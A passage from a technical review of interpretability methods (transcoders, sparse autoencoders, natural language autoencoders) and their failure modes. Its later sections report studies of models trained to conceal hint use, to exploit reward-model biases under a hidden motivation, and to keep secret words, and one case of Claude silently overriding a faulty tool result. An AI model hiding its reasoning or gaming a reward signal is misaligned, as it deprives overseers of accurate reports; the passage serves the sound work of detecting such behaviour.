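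Transcoders can also combine neurons into latents that are easier to interpret. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings each are active in layer 22, and none is specific to red. The transcoder has latents specific to red, which combine two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such latents.

Whether transcoders produce better attribution graphs than neurons depends on the transcoder. At about 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs built with Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons, but graphs built with TopK transcoders did not. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods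 for steering.

### A test that would separate the two positions

The disagreement is largely about latents that resemble no single neuron, such as those for red. If transcoders reveal something that neurons don't, a description of such a latent should predict the model's behaviour better than descriptions of the neurons behind it, but the two should do equally well if neurons are a sufficient basis.

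To find out, researchers could train several transcoders on the same layer and select the latents that recur across them but match no neuron. The same agents would describe these latents and the neurons they combine. The researchers would then remove a latent's contribution from the original model in some trials, switch off individual neurons in others, and compare how well each set of descriptions predicted the new output. The test should use equal numbers of latents and neurons, with random directions as a baseline.

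The choice of texts would matter as much as the choice of units. The texts should include some that activate a latent only weakly and some that are near misses, such as "orange" for a latent labelled "red". *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also proposes gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, because interpretability is most useful where a model behaves unexpectedly. A labelling study announced by inneratom-ai will test the 90% estimate, but a high score for neurons would not rule out a higher one for transcoders.

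## What a layer-by-layer reading misses, and how it does in practical tests

Even apart from attention, mistaken labels and features spread over several layers, the dictionary can mislead a researcher who only wants to know which concepts are present at one layer. A latent for a concept may stay inactive when the concept is present, and a second training run may produce different latents.

### Splitting and absorption

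Larger dictionaries tend to split general features into more specific ones, such as mathematics into algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a harmless case in a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent responds to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". Anyone who needs a single feature for the letter can combine the two.

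Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1), so its vector for the token "short" is (1, 1). A dictionary with two latents can reconstruct this vector exactly in two ways:

- Latent 1 writes (1, 0) and latent 2 writes (0, 1), and both have an activation of 1.
- Latent 2 writes (0.71, 0.71) and is active alone, at 1.41.

The first way uses two active latents with a total activation of 2, and the second uses one with an activation of 1.41. Training favours the second whether the penalty counts active latents or sums their activations. Latent 1 still responds to "sun" and "silver", so it looks like a detector for words starting with S, but it stays inactive on "short".

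This happens because the features form a hierarchy, in which "short" never occurs without "starts with S". In an experiment with four artificial features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

The example with "short" comes from an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 identifies tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but on "short" latent 1085 is active instead. Latent 1085's writing direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it contributes about as much of that direction. Switching off latent 1085 affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other latent.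 The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or sparsity did not eliminate it. First-letter latents tended to miss words at low L0 and respond to the wrong ones at high L0. They were cleanest at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50–100 in layers 13 to 25, so using the same L0 throughout gives latents of uneven quality across layers. A feature that seems to vanish between two layers may only have been absorbed at the second.

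The best-known remedy is Matryoshka training, which nests small dictionaries inside a large one and requires each to reconstruct the vector using only its own latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only latent 1. On "short", its squared error is 1 if latent 1 is active and 2 if it is not, so training favors keeping latent 1 active. Latent 2, in the larger dictionary, then only needs to add (0, 1). *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reported much less absorption than in ordinary SAEs, with slightly worse reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues used the technique in Gemma Scope 2.

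### Different latents from different random starts

SAE training starts from random values, and different starting values can produce different latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an experiment by Paulo and Belrose on Llama-3-8B in which only about 30% of latents recurred in a second run on the same data. Transcoders can be just as unstable. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's retraining test, described earlier, about 31% of latents recurred.

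The instability may be less serious than these figures suggest. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the spaces spanned by groups of latents largely recur across runs even when the individual latents do not. In two dimensions, for example, one run might learn (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). No latent from one run closely matches a latent from the other, but both pairs span the same space.

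A useful baseline for comparisons between layers is the share of latents that recur when a second SAE is trained on the same layer. If 45% of the latents at layer 10 have a match at layer 11, but only 50% have a match in a second SAE trained on layer 10, most of the apparent change between the layers comes from training the SAE.

### Dictionaries for untrained models

As another baseline, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Automatic labelling gave these latents scores similar to those of latents from trained models. A random transformer still passes on information about which token it received, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular words, and a language model can describe them accurately.

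Shi and colleagues cite the reverse experiment, in which the model was trained but the SAE's directions stayed close to their random starting values. In both cases, good scores are possible without learned features. A high labelling score shows that a latent's activity is easy to describe, which is weak evidence that the model learned the concept. The evidence is stronger for latents that depend on context, such as one that activates on a book title but not on the same words elsewhere.

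### When a few activations dominate

Reconstruction scores can also be misleading. In many models, a few entries of the residual stream take extremely large values on a few tokens, often the first in a text. These massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention largely regardless of their content. As a result, most of the variance at a layer can lie along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). PC1's share of the variance, w₁, was between 70% and 99.9% at the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied.

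A dictionary that reconstructs PC1 well has a low FVU even if it reconstructs everything else badly. Delisle and Tan therefore measure content FVU, which leaves PC1 out of both the error and the variance. The two measures are related by

FVU = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

If PC1 accounts for 99% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, a content FVU of 0.30 gives a total FVU of only 0.003. The gap was even larger in the SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, which left 0.04% of the total variance unexplained but 33% of the variance outside PC1.

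PC1 also distorts the search for important latents. Researchers often measure importance by switching off one latent at a time and recording how much the model's loss rises. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents by this measure had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents, even though one would expect the most important latents to recur most reliably.

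The reason is that many combinations of latents can reconstruct the same PC1 value. Suppose the vector is (10, 0), with PC1 as the first entry. One latent that writes (1, 0) could reconstruct it with an activation of 10. So could two latents that write (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), with activations of 6.25 each, because their second entries cancel:

(5, 3.75) + (5, −3.75) = (10, 0)

Switching off the first of the two latents leaves (5, −3.75), whose second entry was not in the original vector. The loss may then rise sharply, making the latent look important even though it represents no concept. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation on four models by removing only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. This did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

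TopK doesn't favor the single latent, because it limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate. An L1 penalty does, because the activations add up to 10 with the single latent and 12.5 with the alternative. With such a penalty added in GPT-2, 94.9% of the top 50 latents recurred, up from 6.4%, while sparsity and content FVU each changed by less than 1%.

Their main remedy removes PC1 before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction. In the models with unstable top latents, the share of top latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Content FVU also fell in every model, by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the others. For existing dictionaries, excluding the few latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking identified stable latents about as well. Across whole dictionaries, though, the share of latents that recurred stayed between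 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the instability of the top latents much better than that of the rest.

Public suites differ greatly in how far total FVU understates the error:

| Public dictionaries | Median ratio of content FVU to total FVU |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |
| Pythia SAEs | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |

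The Qwen-Scope figure includes extremely large activations that the Qwen team excluded from training, mostly those on the first token of a text. When Delisle and Tan excluded roughly the same activations, about 0.8% of the total, the ratio fell to about 1.03 at the layers they tested. The total FVU of these SAEs is therefore a reasonable guide for ordinary tokens.

PC1's share of the variance also changes with depth, which makes FVU hard to compare between layers. In Pythia-1.4B, that share is 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but 11% at layer 23, the last layer. If the dictionaries at layers 12 and 23 both had a content FVU of 0.20 and reconstructed PC1 perfectly, the total FVU would be about 0.014 at layer 12 and 0.178 at layer 23. The last layer would then look almost 13 times as hard to reconstruct.

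Stability can mislead in the same way. With ordinary SAEs, 8% of the top 50 latents recurred at layer 12 and 96% at layer 23. Removing PC1 raised the layer 12 figure to 92%, so most of the apparent difference between the layers came from one direction. Delisle and Tan found a similar problem in crosscoders, but their experiments don't cover transcoders. Early MLPs write the massive activations, so the problem may be worst for transcoders on those layers.

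### Steering and probing against simple baselines

SAEs were also not competitive with simpler methods in AxBench (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues that used Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It tested steering, where each method had to make the model write about a given concept, and detection, where it had to recognise the concept in a text. Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. The best detectors included the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation vector for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

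Part of the failure in steering came from the choice of latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) point out that a latent that responds to a concept may do little to produce it in the output. When they kept only latents with a strong effect on the relevant output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods.

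Delisle and Tan also got better results by changing how they selected latents. They tried to change a model's preference between "is" and "are" by altering five of the 50 most important latents. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the usual ranking, but it succeeded 31.9% of the time when they excluded latents aligned with PC1. Success rose from zero to only 9.0% in GPT-2 and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Kaneko and colleagues' gains from sparse-to-sparse training, described earlier, are mainly over other learned dictionaries, so they don't settle the comparison with prompting.

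The negative results on probing have held up better. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built from SAE latents detected harmful requests less reliably than linear probes on the original activations, especially on kinds of text absent from the training data. The team said it would give SAE research lower priority, although it later published Gemma Scope 2. Chanin and colleagues also found that no Gemma Scope SAE matched a linear probe on the much simpler task of identifying a word's first letter. Removing PC1 didn't help either, changing average probing accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model Delisle and Tan tested.

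A linear probe has two advantages over the SAE in these tests. It can use the whole activation vector, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it learns from labelled examples of the property. SAEs are more useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for, but these tests don't measure that use.

### Do any latents represent reasoning?

Some researchers have used SAEs to look for features of reasoning by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text and selecting the latents that differ most. But words such as "wait" and "let" are also typical of worked solutions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity makes an SAE more likely to pick up these words than the reasoning itself.

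The paper's argument treats an activation vector as the sum of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with how someone phrases the reasoning. Suppose the cue has size 1 along one direction, and the varying part has the same typical size but is spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 each. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4 and perpendicular latents, the best activation for each direction is the true value minus 0.2, or zero if the true value is below 0.2. The cue keeps an activation of 0.8, or 64% of its squared size. Most of the other values fall below 0.2 and become zero. The paper's bound shows that the varying part keeps at most about 5% of its squared size, even though the dictionary contains every direction needed to describe it.

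Ma and colleagues then tested the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They took a few of the words that most activated each latent and inserted them into ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45–90% of the candidates, depending on the combination, including those with only small effects. They classified each latent by its strongest result across several ways of inserting the words. In their main experiments, the effect was large for 23–66% of the candidates.

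For 248 of the remaining latents, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one responded to and wrote counterexamples. For every latent, it found both texts without reasoning that activated the latent and paraphrases of worked solutions that did not. Ma and colleagues classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. A latent might, for example, respond to phrases such as "Let's break down" whether or not reasoning follows.

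The standard is strict, because a few counterexamples are enough to reject a latent. Absorption could also make a sound latent fail on a paraphrase, as latent 6510 fails on "short". Running the same procedure on latents with a widely accepted meaning would show how many of them pass. Amplifying three of the candidates in Gemma 3 12B did not improve its accuracy on mathematics or science questions, and amplifying one of them lowered the science score from 37.9% to 13.6%. The results are evidence against the usual way of finding reasoning features, but Ma and colleagues note that a model may represent reasoning across many latents.

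### Qwen-Scope as a development tool

The Qwen team uses SAE latents to improve models during development. In *Qwen-Scope*, the team used steering to suppress unwanted Chinese, as described earlier. They also activated a latent for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. These results are encouraging but provide little evidence on their own, because they are single examples with no comparison to steering random latents or asking for the style in the prompt.

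Another use is to check whether a benchmark contains redundant questions. The team records which latents are active on the last token of each question and combines them into one list for the whole benchmark. Suppose a question about the percentage of blue spools activates latents for percentages, ratios and thread, and a question about the percentage of red socks activates latents for percentages, ratios and clothing. The second question adds only one new latent, so it probably tests little that the first does not. If a small sample of questions activates most of the latents on the combined list, the rest of the benchmark may be redundant.

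Comparing benchmark questions by the SAE latents they activate takes much less computation than running many models on every question, but the number of shared latents depends on the dictionary. A wider SAE might split "percentages" into several latents and make two questions about percentages look less alike. The method also assumes that questions that activate similar latents test similar skills, so it needs to be checked against model rankings on the full benchmark and on smaller samples.

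The team also uses latents to classify toxic text in several languages and to choose topics for synthetic safety data. During fine-tuning, an additional loss penalizes activity in latents for unwanted languages, so that the model switches language less often. In reinforcement learning, endless repetition is too rare for the model to learn much from it, so the team activates latents linked to repetition to produce more examples of what to avoid. This works even if a latent's label is wrong, as long as the latent reliably causes repetition.

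### Detecting what fine-tuning changed

A dictionary trained on one model may also help detect changes in a later version. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to use hints in multiple-choice questions while writing a plausible explanation that never mentions them. The fine-tuned model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. They then applied Gemma Scope 2 cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), trained on the original model, to the fine-tuned one. Where a CLT reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations badly, fine-tuning has probably added a computation.

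The largest changes were in layers 20 to 23. Singhal and Kumar also found two latents, in layers 12 and 15, that were active on every tested prompt in the fine-tuned model but on none in the original. The method therefore locates changes without retraining the CLTs. Friedman and Song similarly saw the replacement score fall after they edited a single fact.

Finding a change doesn't show what it does. Fine-tuning also altered the format of the answers, and the hint-specific part of the signal was about a tenth the size of the total change. The pattern of reconstruction errors was almost identical for correct and wrong hints (correlation 0.971), which Singhal and Kumar take as proof that the model hides hints regardless of their content. But the two patterns would also correlate strongly if format changes dominated both. A useful control would be a second model fine-tuned to write in the same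 format but acknowledge the hints.

### Describing an activation in words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoid the dictionary altogether. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the difference, an NLA replaces the SAE's list of latents with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h and writes a short text z. The reconstructor receives only the text and predicts the vector. Training minimises

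‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Both copies first learn from summaries written by Claude, because without this step the verbaliser wrote nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that allow a better reconstruction. After training, the NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the vectors, which the researchers had scaled to equal length.

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian and other languages. Well before the model switched languages, the NLAs' texts repeatedly described the user as a native speaker of the other language. The researchers therefore suspected that some training data paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers, and they later found such data. The discovery is good evidence that NLAs can provide useful leads, because the data can be checked without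 trusting the texts.

In a more controlled test, an AI agent had to find the hidden motivation of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The model exploited supposed biases in the system that rated its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA found the motivation 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

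This is a clear advantage over SAEs, though most attempts still failed. The NLA also started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it already contained what that model had learned. Agents that could search the pretraining data did well without an NLA, because the data contained documents describing the biases.

### Invented details and the choice of layer

NLAs invent details, a fault that sparse dictionaries largely avoid. In one example, an NLA's text quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often correct than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred on neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the prompt. Claims about what the model is thinking could be wrong as often, and there is no known answer to check them against.

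It is unclear whether longer training makes this worse. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased with training in open models. Chen reduced the increase by training the NLA to model the range of activations that could fit a text, instead of predicting a single vector.

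Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims more directly. For the last 50 training steps, they used a language model to reward claims it could verify and penalise false ones. They also found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful texts. Every evaluation improved during the first 100 steps, but the texts later became worse at revealing how the model solved mathematical problems, even though reconstruction kept improving.

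An NLA's results also depend on which layer it reads. In the test with the hidden motivation, the successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. One that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not the motivation behind them all. Bazzani and Mossing tested models trained to keep a secret word. For six of these words, an NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B revealed the secret more reliably when it received a vector from an earlier layer. Giving the verbaliser vectors from layers 8 to 35 together also helped with these six. But neither this nor their other changes made NLAs better at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

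An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each vector, so applying it to every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An SAE needs only a matrix multiplication and a threshold for each vector, so it can cover far more text.

The two methods can also support each other. In one test, a faulty tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum. The correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then built an attribution graph, which showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original question and that the model attended more strongly to this earlier answer than to the tool's result.
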